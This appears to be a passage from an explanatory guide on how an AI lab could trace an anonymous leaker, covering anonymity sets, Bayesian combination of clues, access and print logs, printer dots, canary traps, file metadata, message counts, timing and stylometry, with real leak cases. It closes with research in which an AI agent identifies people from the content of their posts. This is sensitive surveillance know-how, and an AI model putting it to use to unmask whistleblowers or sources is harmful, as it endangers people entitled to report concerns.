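Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025) found in *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation* that language models make the same mistake when asked how many people match the details in a post. One model treated autism and social anxiety as unrelated, though people with one are more likely to have the other. The researchers' method first has a model work out which details depend on each other, then estimates each one separately and combines the estimates. Its answer was within a factor of five of the human annotators' figure about 73% of the time. *Beyond Direct Identifiers*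 (2026) describes how software could use these estimates to rewrite a text automatically.

A tool that estimates how many people match a set of details might show a source how quickly those details add up. Krsek, Ritter and colleagues give an example in *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (2026): about 170 million women live in the United States, but only around 11 million of them play tennis. They asked 44 Reddit users to finish comic strips about people who saw such an estimate before posting. In 79 of the 132 endings, the character changed the post and escaped identification. These outcomes were imagined, though, and the participants also thought that people would need advice on what to change. A bigger difficulty for a researcher at an AI lab is that the models rely on population statistics, while the lab can use its own meeting invitations and access logs to count the people who match.

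### A second disclosure

Suppose the reporter publishes another story a month later, about something that 15 people knew. That story alone would leave 3.9 bits of uncertainty about the source. If the lab thinks both stories came from the same person, it will check which of these 15 people were also among the 12 who opened the schedule.

The number of names left depends on where the second fact came from. If the other 14 people who knew it were drawn at random from the 60-person project, two or three of the researcher's eleven fellow suspects would probably be among them (11 × 14/59 ≈ 2.6). If they were drawn at random from the whole company, the expected number would be only 0.05 (11 × 14/2,999), and the researcher would almost certainly be the only person on both lists. A source therefore takes a greater risk by passing on something she learned outside her team than by keeping to a subject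 her close colleagues also know about. The same applies to facts she adds in answer to a reporter's follow-up questions, if the reporter publishes them.

The lab may be wrong to assume a single source. If two employees talked to the reporter independently, comparing the lists of people who knew each fact could turn up nobody on both lists, or only one innocent person who happened to know both facts.

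### How a weak clue becomes strong evidence

Once the list of suspects is short, the lab can use clues that would be worthless in a search of the whole company. Suppose ten people are equally suspect and exactly one is the source. The investigator assumes that a source would use Tor at work with probability 0.5, and that anyone else would do so with probability 0.02. The network logs show that, of the ten, only Dana used Tor.

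To see how much this matters, the investigator can compare Dana with any one of the others, such as Eli:

1. If Dana is the source, then a source used Tor (0.5) and Eli, who is innocent, did not (0.98). Multiplying these gives 0.49.
2. If Eli is the source, then Dana used Tor although she is innocent (0.02), and Eli did not although he is the source (0.5). Multiplying these gives 0.01.
3. The other eight people are innocent in both cases and did not use Tor, so they make no difference to the comparison.

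The odds are therefore 49 to 1 that the source is Dana rather than Eli, and Dana is favored by the same odds over each of the other eight people. One log entry has raised the probability that she is the source from 10% to 49/(49 + 9), or about 84%, and reduced the entropy from 3.3 bits to 1.1.

That leaves a 16% chance that Dana is innocent. The risk of a mistake is higher than the 2% an investigator might infer from the share of innocent people who use Tor at work, because the list includes at least nine innocent people. The chance that one or more of nine would use Tor is about 17% (1 − 0.98^9). If the lab dismissed the Tor user in every case like this, it would dismiss an innocent person and keep the source about one time in six.

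The result is also sensitive to the assumptions, as the following table shows. Each row changes one assumption and keeps the others the same.

| Assumption | Chance that the Tor user is the source |
|---|---|
| As in the example | 84% |
| There are 60 suspects instead of ten | 45% |
| Innocent people use Tor at work with probability 0.1 | 50% |
| A source uses Tor at work with probability 0.05 | 22% |
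| There is a 50% chance that the source isn't on the list | 63% |

An AI lab employs security engineers and privacy researchers, some of whom use Tor for work, so on some teams the figure may be closer to 0.1 than 0.02. The investigator could check this in old network logs. Finding out how often sources use Tor at work is much harder, because the lab doesn't know who most of them were. A source who has read SecureDrop's instructions will avoid the office network. If sources are less likely than their colleagues to use Tor at work, then using it there is evidence of innocence.

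The list of suspects may also be missing the right name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) say that the difficulty of matching a pseudonymous account to other profiles depends on the number of candidates and the chance that the right person is among them. If that chance is low, almost any guess will be wrong. A leak inquiry at a lab usually has few candidates, and the investigator may feel sure that one of them is the source. But an access log doesn't include someone who read the schedule over a colleague's shoulder.

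Clues also add up quickly. Suppose Dana opened the schedule late on the night before the article appeared, and the investigator thinks this alone makes her three times as likely to be the source as any one colleague. Combined with the earlier clue, it makes her 147 times as likely as each colleague, and the probability that she is the source rises to 94%. This calculation is valid only if the two clues are independent. If a security engineer works late and uses Tor for her job, both clues have the same innocent explanation, and treating them as separate evidence would overstate the probability that she is the source.

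Diaz, Troncoso and Danezis (2007) point out in *Does Additional Information Always Reduce Anonymity?* that new information can also make the investigator less certain. If Dana proves that she was using Tor for an assigned task and could not have contacted the reporter, nine equally likely suspects remain and the entropy goes back up to 3.2 bits. But the real source is now under more suspicion, because the probability the investigator assigns to them rises from less than 2% to 11% once Dana is cleared.

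### Acting without proof

A civil court would normally have to find it more likely than not that Dana was the source, and a criminal court would require much stronger proof. Her employer doesn't have to meet either standard before it acts. Most private-sector employees in the United States work "at will", so the company can dismiss them without proving misconduct, though not for a reason the law forbids, such as retaliation for protected whistleblowing. It can also take someone off a project, remove their access to files or leave them out of meetings without mentioning the leak.

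It may even be in the lab's interest to act on a weak suspicion. Suppose the lab expects the source to leak again, and another leak would cost it ten times as much as losing one employee. Then dismissing someone is worthwhile once there is more than a 10% chance that they are the source. With three equally likely suspects, each at 33%, the lab could justify dismissing all three, even though two would be innocent. Staufer, Pallas and Berendt (2024) warn in *Silencing the Risk, Not the Whistle* that a company could fire a whole department of five in retaliation. An anonymity set of five makes the source harder to single out, but it doesn't protect her from an employer willing to punish the whole group.

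Even if nobody is dismissed, innocent colleagues can be drawn into the investigation. Apple interviewed all 29 employees who knew about the Asteroid slides, and most or all of them had presumably done nothing wrong. Colleagues may also become reluctant to raise concerns. Three OpenAI safety researchers who disputed their dismissals in an open letter said the firings could have a "chilling" effect on employees (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*).

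Anonymity can also make it harder for the source to get legal help afterwards. Protect explains that under British whistleblowing law, an employee has to show that she was mistreated because of her disclosure. An employer that has quietly worked out who she is can say it never knew because the report was anonymous. *Anonymity and unnamed concerns*, guidance from Scotland's Independent National Whistleblowing Officer, tells staff that they have less legal protection if they don't give their name. Berendt and Schiffner note that the EU's more generous whistleblowing directive protects people who report anonymously and suffer retaliation after someone identifies them, provided they meet its other conditions. But they would still need evidence of why the company acted. An innocent colleague blamed for the report may be in an even weaker position because they made no disclosure.

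### Why an earlier complaint marks a person out

Many sources have already told their employer about the problem. Berendt and Schiffner quote the privacy scholar Alan Westin, who wrote in 1981 that whistleblowers usually complain internally first and go to the authorities or the media if that fails. Managers know this, so when a story appears, they are likely to remember who objected.

Suppose the researcher emailed her manager to protest about the skipped test, and none of the other eleven suspects did. If half of all sources complain internally first, and only 5% of other employees in the same position do, the calculation used for Tor makes her 19 times as likely as each colleague to be the source. The probability that she is the source rises from 8% to 63%. The manager received the email, so the lab has this clue without searching any logs. A spoken remark to a colleague could have the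 same effect if the colleague repeats it.

The figure would be much lower if other people had objected as well. If four of the twelve had complained, each of those four would have about a 23% probability of being the source.

There are still good reasons to complain first. The lab might run the test, which would fix the problem without a leak. If the lab later punished the researcher for raising her concern, a dated email in her own name would help her show that it knew about the concern, though not that it knew she had talked to a reporter. But if she complains under her name, gets nowhere, and then tries to leak anonymously, the lab already has an email linking her to the concern.

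### Detail that convinces and detail that identifies

A recipient who doesn't know the source can't judge her by her job or reputation, so the report itself has to be convincing. Carmarthenshire County Council's *Whistleblowing Policy April 2026* (2026) describes anonymous concerns to the Welsh council's staff as "much less powerful" than named ones, and it lets an official decide whether to consider them. Adding detail can make an anonymous report more persuasive, but each detail may remove people from the anonymity set.

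Staufer and colleagues illustrate this with an invented employee, Jane Doe, who sees her manager pour a toxic resin into a sink. They compare three ways she could report it:

- The first version names the manager, the date, the room and the resin, and mentions that the sink is shaped like a clover leaf. Jane could be any of the five people in the manager's group, or someone from another group who was nearby.
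- The second leaves out the manager's name but says that the head of the group did it "after our group meeting". The word "our" shows that the writer belongs to the group. If only Jane stayed behind after the meeting, the sentence identifies her.
- The third says that somebody poured a liquid into something on some date. It could have come from anyone in the company, and neither the company nor a court would do anything about it.

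The second version has fewer names than the first but exposes Jane more. Deleting names protects a source poorly if the text still shows where she was standing or which group she belongs to. The third version also contains a spelling mistake that a colleague might recognise.

Some details matter much more to the case than others. Staufer and colleagues observe that whether the manager broke the law may depend on the substance, but probably not on the shape of the sink. Jane could leave out the shape without weakening her report. Berendt and Schiffner suggest that reporting systems encourage people to be as vague as they can while giving enough detail to justify an investigation.

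The researcher can sort her own details in the same way. If she says only that the lab cut corners on a launch, any of the 60 people on the project could be the source, but a reporter has nothing to publish. If she says that the lab waived its biological-weapons test, the suspects are the dozen people who opened the schedule. She can't avoid narrowing the suspects this far, because the story is about the waiver. The remark from the meeting would narrow the twelve to three and mainly adds colour, so including it isn't worth the added risk. Details that everyone at the lab knows, such as the launch date and the wording of the testing policy, don't narrow the suspects further, and they give the reporter something to check.

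However, she can't do this sorting with much confidence. Staufer and colleagues say that writers often can't determine the size of the anonymity set from a text, because they don't know what other information an investigator could compare it with. For example, all 60 people on the project had permission to open the schedule, so the researcher may believe that any of them could have read it, but the access log shows that only twelve did.

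## How do access logs, contact records and timing point to a source?

Large companies record who opened, copied, printed or searched for a file because they need to detect hackers, trace faults and satisfy auditors. These records may go unread for months, but after a leak an investigator can compare what different systems recorded on the same days.

### What a large employer records

On the Monday in the invented case, the researcher used her work laptop to look for a reporter and reopened the schedule. Suppose she also printed the schedule and copied it to a USB stick that day. These steps could leave entries in several logs.

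| Record | What it usually contains | What the researcher's entries would show |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-ins | Account, device, location and time | She logged in at the office that morning |
| Document views and searches | File name or search term, user and time | She reopened the schedule |
| Downloads and USB use | File name and size, serial number of the drive | She copied the schedule to a drive she had never used at work |
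| Printing | User, printer, file name, number of pages and time | She printed two pages |
| Network traffic | Sites contacted, amount of data and time | Her laptop contacted the newspaper and LinkedIn |
| Badge swipes | Door, badge and time | She was in the building when the pages came out |
| Screen activity on a managed laptop | Programs used, sometimes keystrokes or screenshots | She searched for AI reporters and read the tips page |

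Few companies keep all of these, and screen recording is probably the rarest. The network log usually shows only which site someone visited, but monitoring software on the laptop can record the page as well.

American government staff with security clearances work under much closer monitoring. The Intercept's *The Metadata Trap* (2019), which draws on court filings from seven leak prosecutions, describes workplaces that log every database search and every secret document an employee opens or prints. According to a filing in the case of Terry Albury, an FBI agent in Minneapolis, sixteen people had opened one of the 27 documents that a news site published, and Albury's computer had opened more than two-thirds of the set.

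Albury pasted screenshots of secret documents into files that he printed but never saved, apparently to avoid leaving copies. The FBI could still reconstruct what he did on 10 May 2016 almost minute by minute. He opened two documents between 12:34 and 12:50 p.m., pasted two screenshots into a blank Word file 19 minutes later, pasted eleven more into a spreadsheet over the next 45 minutes, and printed the spreadsheet at 5:29 p.m. The following year he photographed his screen with a digital camera, and a security camera filmed him doing it on three days. He pleaded guilty and received a four-year sentence.

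Print systems can keep copies of the pages that staff print. In January 2026, prosecutors charged Aurelio Luis Perez-Lugones, an IT specialist for a government contractor, with unlawfully keeping classified information. They allege that he pasted cropped screenshots of an intelligence report into a Word file with the default name "Document1" and printed it. An ordinary print log would have contained only that harmless name. But his employer could retrieve copies of the printed pages, as The Intercept's *FBI's Washington Post Investigation Shows How Your Printer Can Snitch on You* (2026) points out. Private companies can buy the same feature in print-management products such as PaperCut, which can archive an image of every page. Staff may not know that their employer has turned it on.

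### How guarding model weights adds to the records

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has a copy can run the model, so AI labs guard them more closely than ordinary business files. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it described limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights, and controls on which programs can run on staff computers.

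A limit on outgoing data that is designed to stop the theft of a model would not stop someone from sending a reporter a photograph of a two-page schedule. The weights of a large model can take up a terabyte, about half a million times as much as a two-megabyte photograph. But to enforce the limit, the lab needs to measure how much data each computer sends and where it goes. If it keeps those measurements, an investigator who knows roughly when the reporter received the photograph can search them for a small upload around that time.

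The other two measures also leave useful traces. A request for access to the weights creates an entry that names the requester and the approver. If the researcher tries to open Tor Browser on her work laptop, the software that blocks unapproved programs may log the attempt, even though she never connected to Tor.

Labs apply their strictest controls near the model weights, while a launch schedule may sit on an office server with ordinary logs. A researcher who works directly with the weights could therefore be watched more closely than a colleague in the press office who read the same schedule. Labs seldom disclose how long they keep these records.

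### Reality Winner and the six people who printed a report

In 2017, the NSA and the FBI took four days to trace a leaked document to Reality Winner, a contractor at an NSA site in Georgia, and obtain her confession. On 9 May she had printed a top-secret report about Russian attempts to hack American election officials, and she later mailed it to The Intercept. The Intercept (2017), which published its story on 5 June, said it had received the document anonymously and did not know who had sent it. Its efforts to verify the document still helped the investigators.

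The FBI agent Justin Garrick (2017) set out the sequence in *Application for a Search Warrant*:

1. On 24 May, a reporter texted photographs of the pages to a government contractor he knew and asked whether they were genuine. He mentioned that they had come by post from Augusta, Georgia, where Winner lived. The contractor thought they were fake.
2. On 30 May, the newsroom contacted the NSA about its planned story and gave the agency a copy of the document.
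3. The NSA noticed that the pages looked folded or creased, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out by hand.
4. The agency checked who had accessed the report since its release on 5 May and found that six people had printed it.
5. It then examined the desk computers of those six people. Only Winner had been in email contact with the newsroom.

FBI agents went to Winner's home on 3 June. She admitted printing the report, taking it out of the office and mailing it, according to Garrick's *Criminal Complaint* (2017).

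Emails unrelated to the leak separated Winner from the other five suspects. On 30 March, five weeks before the report existed, she had apparently used her personal Gmail account to ask the news site for transcripts of a podcast. Many innocent people email news sites, but this contact stood out because there were only six suspects.

Winner's other records strengthened the suspicion. She had found the report by searching for particular terms, its subject had nothing to do with her job, and it was the only intelligence report she printed that month. A colleague who worked on Russian hacking would have had an innocent reason to print it. The records didn't prove that Winner had mailed the document, but they gave the FBI an obvious person to question first.

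The copy that the newsroom gave the NSA showed exactly which report had leaked, and its creases suggested that someone had printed it, so the agency could check the print log. Without the creases, the agency would also have had to consider anyone who had read the report on a screen and photographed it. The postmark probably mattered less, because the contractor told the NSA about his exchange with the reporter on 1 June, when the agency already had the document and could search its own logs.

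The Intercept later argued that Winner's email and printing history alone would have made her the prime suspect. The site had an interest in that conclusion because it had acknowledged falling short of its own standards in one case, but the affidavits largely support it. The NSA would probably have checked its print log anyway once the story appeared. The newsroom gave the agency a copy first, which let the investigation start six days before publication.

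### What the yellow dots did and did not do

Many people believe that Winner was identified through marks left by the printer. Colour laser printers commonly add tiny yellow dots, too faint to notice, to every page. The dots encode the printer's serial number and the time of printing. The published scan of the NSA report contained such dots, and Errata Security (2017) decoded them with a tool from the EFF. They showed a time of 6:20 on 9 May 2017 and a serial number, which the NSA could have matched with its print log.

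Garrick's affidavits don't mention the dots, and the EFF thinks they quite possibly played no part in the investigation. Outsiders decoded them only after the story appeared, when Winner had already confessed. The NSA may have examined the dots on its own copy earlier, but Quartz concludes that it probably didn't need them.

If Winner had never emailed the newsroom, the dots might still have singled her out from the six people who printed the report, because she may have been the only one using that printer at that minute. At a company without a print log, the dots could identify the machine and the time, and the company could then check who had swiped into that part of the building.

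The FBI found much of its supporting evidence after it had identified Winner as a suspect. Her phone contained a photograph, taken in February, of a web page listing eight SecureDrop sites. Its browser history showed that she had looked at the news site's tips page on the evening of 9 May. Her laptop had a copy of Tor Browser. She had read about safer ways to contact a newsroom but then sent the document by post, which left less of a trail than printing it had. She pleaded guilty in 2018 and received a sentence of just over five years.

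### Canary traps and other marked copies

The printer Winner used would have marked the pages no matter who printed them. An employer can also mark copies on purpose. In a canary trap, it gives each reader a slightly different version of a document, so that a leaked copy shows which reader it came from.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in 2022 that the company had once caught a leaker by sending staff emails that looked identical but had either one or two spaces between sentences. Each gap works like a binary digit, so twelve gaps allow 2^12, or 4,096, patterns, enough to give all 3,000 people at the researcher's lab their own version.

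The investigator has to see the gaps between sentences to read the code. Three consecutive sentences contain only two gaps, which allow four patterns of single and double spaces and would narrow 3,000 suspects to about 750. Web pages normally display two spaces as one, so an online article that quotes the email as ordinary text removes the mark. The trap works best against someone who forwards the email or sends a screenshot that the newsroom then publishes.

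Altered wording is harder to remove. If the lab sent its schedule to twelve people and wrote "waived" in four copies, "skipped" in four and "deferred" in four, a reporter who quoted the word "waived" would cut the suspects from twelve to four. If three words in the document varied this way, the lab could make 27 versions (3 × 3 × 3), enough to give every reader a different one.

An altered fact can survive even a complete rewrite. If the lab gave each reader a different launch date, it could tell whose copy an article came from whenever the article mentioned the date. But staff would be working from wrong information, and they might notice the differences when they talked to one another. Differences in content are also hard to maintain in a file that several people edit together, so marked wording is more likely in an emailed memo than in a live schedule.

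An invisible watermark avoids these problems because every reader sees the same words. Software can insert characters that take up no space on the screen, shift lines or letters slightly, or overlay a faint pattern that encodes the reader's username. Whether the mark survives depends on how the source copies the document.

| Mark | After photographing the document | After retyping it word for word | After paraphrasing it |
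|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters in the text | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Altered spacing or layout | Often remains | Gone, unless the typist copies the spacing | Gone |
| Faint screen pattern or printer dots | May remain | Gone | Gone |
| Altered wording | Remains | Remains | Mostly gone |
| Altered fact | Remains | Remains | Remains if the new text mentions it |

A source can't easily check a printed page for tracking marks, because she may not be able to see them. Errata Security recommends converting the page to pure black and white to remove yellow tracking dots. The EFF has found evidence of a newer method that slightly moves dots the printer would have printed anyway, and removing the colour may not undo those shifts.

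Some documents become marked by accident, which can have the same effect as a canary trap. In *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41 for Warrants*, the FBI agent Johnson (2026) describes a classified report that ended with four bullet points. Perez-Lugones's screenshot allegedly cut off one of them, making it illegible. Three days after he printed the screenshot, the Washington Post quoted only the other three.

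Ordinary edits to a file can also narrow the list of possible sources. Suppose someone added "waived" to the lab's schedule on Tuesday afternoon and changed it to "complete" on Thursday morning. A photograph that shows "waived" must show a version that existed between those times, so the lab can set aside anyone who opened the file only before or after that period.

Even a perfect mark identifies only a copy, and someone other than its recipient may have had access to it. According to press accounts, a canary trap at Tesla in Musk's early years there failed when the general counsel forwarded his own version of a memo to colleagues. Anyone who received it could have leaked a copy that pointed to him. An employee who leaves a marked page on a desk could be wrongly blamed in the same way.

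### Data inside files and photographs

A file can identify someone even if nobody deliberately marked it. Word documents usually store the names of the author and the last person to save the file. Errata Security warns that someone who opens a leaked Office document and accidentally saves it can leave their own traces in it, as happened repeatedly with the election documents WikiLeaks published. A source might add her own name this way, or a recipient might add a misleading one.

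Photographs can contain the phone's model, the time and the GPS coordinates. In 2012, Vice magazine revealed where the software entrepreneur John McAfee was hiding by publishing a picture of him without removing the coordinates. For a source inside a company, the time may matter more than the place. If the data in the researcher's photograph shows it was taken at 10:42 on Monday, the lab can check who had the schedule open then.

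Removing this data may still leave other clues. Every camera sensor has small irregularities that leave a faint pattern of noise in its pictures. A forensic examiner can sometimes use this pattern to match an anonymous photograph with others from the same phone, such as those on the owner's social media page, though resizing and compression make this harder. Redaction can also fail. Someone who draws a black bar over a name in a PDF may leave the name underneath, where readers can copy it out. Errata Security says the New York Times made this mistake with one of Snowden's documents.

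Sending a link to a document can be riskier than sending a copy. If the researcher sends a reporter a link to the schedule on the lab's file server, the reporter probably can't open it without an account, but the server may still log his internet address and the time of his attempt. The link may also contain a code that shows who created it.

### What contact records reveal without the messages

An access log lists people who could have passed on a document. An investigator needs contact records to find out which of them was in touch with the reporter, and those records can be incriminating even if every message is encrypted.

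Natalie Edwards was a senior adviser at FinCEN, the part of the US Treasury that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions. From October 2017 she gave some of these reports to a journalist, whose news organisation used them in about 12 articles over a year. She photographed many of them and sent the images through an encrypted app, according to the Justice Department's *Former Senior Fincen Employee Pleads Guilty*.

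In the summer of 2018, investigators obtained a pen register order for her phone. Such an order lets them collect the numbers, times and sizes of communications, but not what anyone wrote. Techdirt's *DOJ Rings Up Another Leaker* reproduces the part of the complaint that lists what they found:

- On 1 August, the day after one article appeared, her phone and the reporter's exchanged about 70 messages in roughly 20 minutes, soon after midnight. The order had been in force for about six hours.
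- On 2 August, about a week before the next article, they exchanged about 541 messages.
- On 10 August, the day that article appeared, they exchanged about 11.

A FinCEN official and a reporter who was writing about FinCEN's confidential files exchanged 541 messages in one day. A single message might have been a wrong number or a refusal to comment, but 541 are hard to explain innocently. The investigators could conclude this from the number of messages, without reading any of them.

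Investigators read the messages later, after a warrant let them search Edwards's phone, where many were still stored. They also found the reports on a flash drive that FinCEN had given her. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, Edwards pleaded guilty to conspiracy in January 2020 and received a six-month sentence.

Investigators have not explained how they obtained the message counts from an encrypted app. The Intercept thinks the company behind the app most likely supplied them under the court order, and Signal's founder said it was not Signal. The counts would be much harder to get from a service that doesn't collect or keep them, but the choice of app would not have protected the messages stored on Edwards's phone.

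Disappearing messages can also leave evidence. When FBI agents stopped Perez-Lugones on 8 January 2026, he unlocked his phone for them. Johnson writes that it contained a Signal chat with Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter, in which messages disappeared after a day. Agents photographed the remaining messages, including a file he had allegedly sent her that day. His phone's contact entry for her also listed the Post as her employer.

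Records on the recipient's side can expose a source too. While investigating James Wolfe, a Senate aide, the Justice Department obtained years of the reporter Ali Watkins's phone and email records, some from her time at university. In the Perez-Lugones case, the FBI searched Natanson's home and took her phone, two laptops and a smartwatch. Johnson's affidavit also used an article in which Natanson described how she found and protected her sources. She said that some of the Signal messages she received became stories, and the article linked to one that allegedly drew on a report Perez-Lugones had printed.

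An AI lab cannot get a pen register order, but it has its own email, phone and network records. If the researcher uses Signal on a personal phone over the office Wi-Fi, the lab may be able to see that the phone contacted Signal's servers at 1:15 p.m., but not whom she wrote to. At a company where many people use Signal, that is weak evidence on its own, but it becomes stronger when the lab combines it with the time of another event.

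### Matching events by time

Investigators can use timestamps to connect logs from separate systems. The file server, the office network and the newspaper's website identify people differently and record different things, but all of them record when something happened. Investigators can put the entries in order and look for someone who opened the document and then contacted a recipient in the few days before the story appeared. OpenAI has reportedly automated part of the search for people who could have seen leaked text.

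Johnson's affidavit relies heavily on such a sequence. It lists the dates when Perez-Lugones allegedly used five classified reports or summaries alongside the dates of five Washington Post articles.

| Alleged access | Article | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Printed on 28 October 2025 | 31 October | 3 days |
| Printed on 5 November | 11 November | 6 days |
| Printed on 4 December | 8 December | 4 days |
| Viewed on 5 January 2026 | 6 January | 1 day |
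| Accessed on 8 January | 9 January | 1 day |

The dates alone would be weaker evidence than they appear in the table. Suppose that each employee of a 3,000-person company prints something on one day in ten, at random. A given employee would have a 1 − 0.9^6, or about 47%, chance of printing something in the six days before a particular article, and about a 2.3% chance of doing so before all five. About 68 innocent employees would therefore fit the whole pattern. The allegation against Perez-Lugones is much stronger because the logs connect him with the same reports that the articles quoted or summarised. Very few people are likely to have opened all five reports, each shortly before the matching article.

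Investigators in the Harvard case had only the time of a message and a record of who had used Tor, with no document to trace. At about 8:30 a.m. on 16 December 2013, university officials and the president of the student newspaper received emails saying that there were bombs on campus. The sender, Eldo Kim, was a student who wanted to avoid a 9 a.m. final exam. He had used Tor to reach a service that creates temporary email addresses, according to The Harvard Crimson (2013).

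Investigators presumably recognised the sender's internet address as that of a Tor relay. Tor hid Kim's own address, but Harvard's records showed that he had connected to Tor over the university's network before the emails arrived. An FBI agent and a campus police officer questioned him that evening, and he confessed.

Schneier (2013), in *Tor User Identified by FBI*, inferred from the complaint that the FBI had obtained a list of people who used Tor on the Harvard network and gone through them one by one. He added that using a rare security tool makes someone a more likely suspect. Traffic correlation inside Tor requires an observer to record both ends of a connection, but Harvard needed only its own log and the time on an email. The log did not prove that Kim had sent the threat, and investigators would have needed more evidence if he had not confessed.

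A leak usually gives investigators a less exact time than a bomb threat does. Harvard knew when the emails had arrived and could concentrate on the hours before. The researcher's lab would know only that the source contacted the reporter between the time someone typed "waived" on the schedule and the reporter's first call to the press office. Over two weeks, more innocent people will have used Tor, opened Signal or visited the newspaper's site. If the reporter calls the morning after receiving the photograph, the lab has far fewer records to search.

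Clock errors and time zone differences can also put events in the wrong order. The time encoded in the tracking dots on the document Reality Winner leaked came from the printer's internal clock, which may not have been accurate. Some systems record local time and others use Coordinated Universal Time, so an entry for 6 p.m. in San Francisco may appear under the next day's date. An investigator who misses the difference could wrongly conclude that the source opened a document after the reporter had it, and rule that person out.

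A more common mistake is to treat ordinary work as suspicious because it happened shortly before a story. People tend to read a document when it is new, and reporters try to publish while the information is still current. If the lab circulates its schedule on Monday and the article appears on Friday, all twelve readers will have opened it within the past week, so the timing doesn't help identify which of them was the source.

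The researcher's second look at the schedule is more revealing. Suppose the article appears three weeks after the schedule went round, and only two of the twelve readers opened the file in the week before publication. One is a launch coordinator who has opened it every working day since January. The other is the researcher, who had not opened it for 18 days, then opened it a few minutes after her laptop loaded a newspaper's tips page.

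## How well can writing style identify a source?

An access log can show that the researcher in the invented case opened the schedule, but not that she wrote to a reporter. If the lab obtains something the source wrote, it can compare the text with each suspect's known writing. This method, stylometry, identifies an author from measurable writing habits.

The lab often has no such text. A reporter who receives the researcher's photograph and message will seldom publish the full message, and the schedule shows the writing habits of whoever typed it, not hers. Stylometry becomes useful to the lab if an article quotes her at length, she posts something unsigned online, or she sends the company her exact words through an internal reporting channel.

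### Measuring a style

Stylometry relies more on common words than on unusual ones. Function words such as "the", "but" and "which" carry little meaning and appear in texts on any subject. Mikros (2025) explains in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, a review of the field, that writers choose these words without much thought, which makes them harder to disguise than a favourite phrase. Researchers also count punctuation marks and short runs of letters, and measure sentence length and variety of vocabulary.

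A single writing habit is weak evidence of who wrote a text, but many habits together add up to a profile. In a 2012 blog post, *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives the example of how often someone uses "since" rather than "because", which typically provides less than one bit of information about the person's identity. Twelve expressions linked the anonymous manifesto of Ted Kaczynski, the American mail bomber known as the Unabomber, to his other writing. They included "at any rate", "clearly" and "presumably", which are ordinary individually but rare as a set.

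A standard method called Burrows' Delta works as follows:

1. The investigator counts how often each of the most common words appears in the unsigned text and in each suspect's known writing.
2. The investigator converts each frequency into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the group's average.
3. For each suspect, the investigator takes the gap between the two z-scores for every word and averages the gaps.
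4. The suspect with the smallest average is the closest match.

Here is an invented example with two suspects and three words.

| Word | Unsigned text | Ana's messages | Ben's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| but | +1.2 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| which | −0.5 | −0.8 | +0.7 |
| since | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| Average gap from the unsigned text | | 0.23 | 1.20 |

Ana is the closer match, though a real comparison would use hundreds of words. The method always produces a closest match, even if neither Ana nor Ben wrote the text.

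Identifying a writer by style also takes a fair amount of text. Suppose Ana uses "since" five times in every 1,000 words and Ben uses it ten times. In 10,000 words the expected counts are 50 and 100, and chance would rarely move either by more than 20 or so. In a 200-word message the expected counts are one and two, so finding the word once is almost no evidence of which of them wrote it.

Modern stylometry dates from the early 1960s, when the statisticians Mosteller and Wallace used it to identify who wrote the disputed Federalist papers. For decades afterwards, researchers tested it on small groups of candidates. *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification* (Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues, 2012) raised the number of candidates from about 300 to 100,000, using blogs. The algorithm's best guess was right about 20% of the time, and 30–35% of the time for authors with 40 to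 50 posts to compare. When it was set to give an answer only if its confidence was high enough, more than 80% of its answers were right, and it still identified 10,000 of the 100,000 authors, according to Narayanan's post.

### Style and content

A submission's content can point to its source even if the writer disguises stylistic habits, such as a preference for "since" over "because". For example, a remark that the lab moved its launch date points to the people who knew about the launch.

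Style and topic are hard to separate in practice. A security engineer uses the word "credential" often because of her job rather than her taste. In *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) treat it as an open question whether the two can be fully separated, and cite work in which supposedly neutral measures of style varied with the topic.

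An investigator may not care whether writing style or content led to the right name, but a source should, because she can reword a sentence and still reveal the same information.

### Finding people by what they write about

Lermen and colleagues showed in February 2026 that an AI system can often identify people mainly from the content of their posts. They collected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, so their identities were known. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and account handles. An AI agent then searched the web for the person described. It correctly named 226 of the 338 (67%), named the wrong person 25 times and gave no answer for the rest, so 90% of its answers were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

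The researchers also tried the agent on people who really were anonymous. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. In 33 of the interviews, the scientists discussed their past research. The agent suggested names for 11 of these scientists. The researchers checked the names by hand and judged nine to be right, but could not be certain. When a scientist describes an unusual project, the agent can try to match it to a published paper, and an AI lab employee who describes one in an unsigned post takes the same risk.

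For larger tests, Lermen and colleagues divided the work into four steps:

1. **Extract.** A model turns someone's posts into a short profile with details such as jobs, interests and places.
2. **Search.** Software converts each profile into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the most similar profiles among the candidates.
3. **Reason.** A model reads the best 100 or so and picks one, or none. A stronger model checks the choice.
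4. **Calibrate.** The system gives each match a confidence score and stays silent below a chosen threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer answers, but more of them are right.

This system searched for the Hacker News accounts of people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles. With the threshold set so that 90% of its answers were right, it found 68.3% of the accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55.2% among 89,000, a drop of only 13 percentage points for a pool 89 times as large. At a stricter threshold, where 99% of answers were right, search alone found 4.4% of the accounts, and adding the reasoning step raised that to 45.1%.

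Users were also easier to link when they had shared more small details. In a test on film discussions, the system tried to link two halves of the same Reddit user's activity. At 90% precision, it succeeded for 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both halves and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

These tests were easier than a real search for someone hiding their identity. People who link a forum account to their LinkedIn page are probably not trying to stay anonymous, and two halves of one Reddit history resemble each other more than a person's public and secret accounts would. The tests on LinkedIn profiles also always included the right account among the candidates. Lermen and colleagues accept that they may have overestimated recall, but argue that wrong guesses should be no more common in real use.

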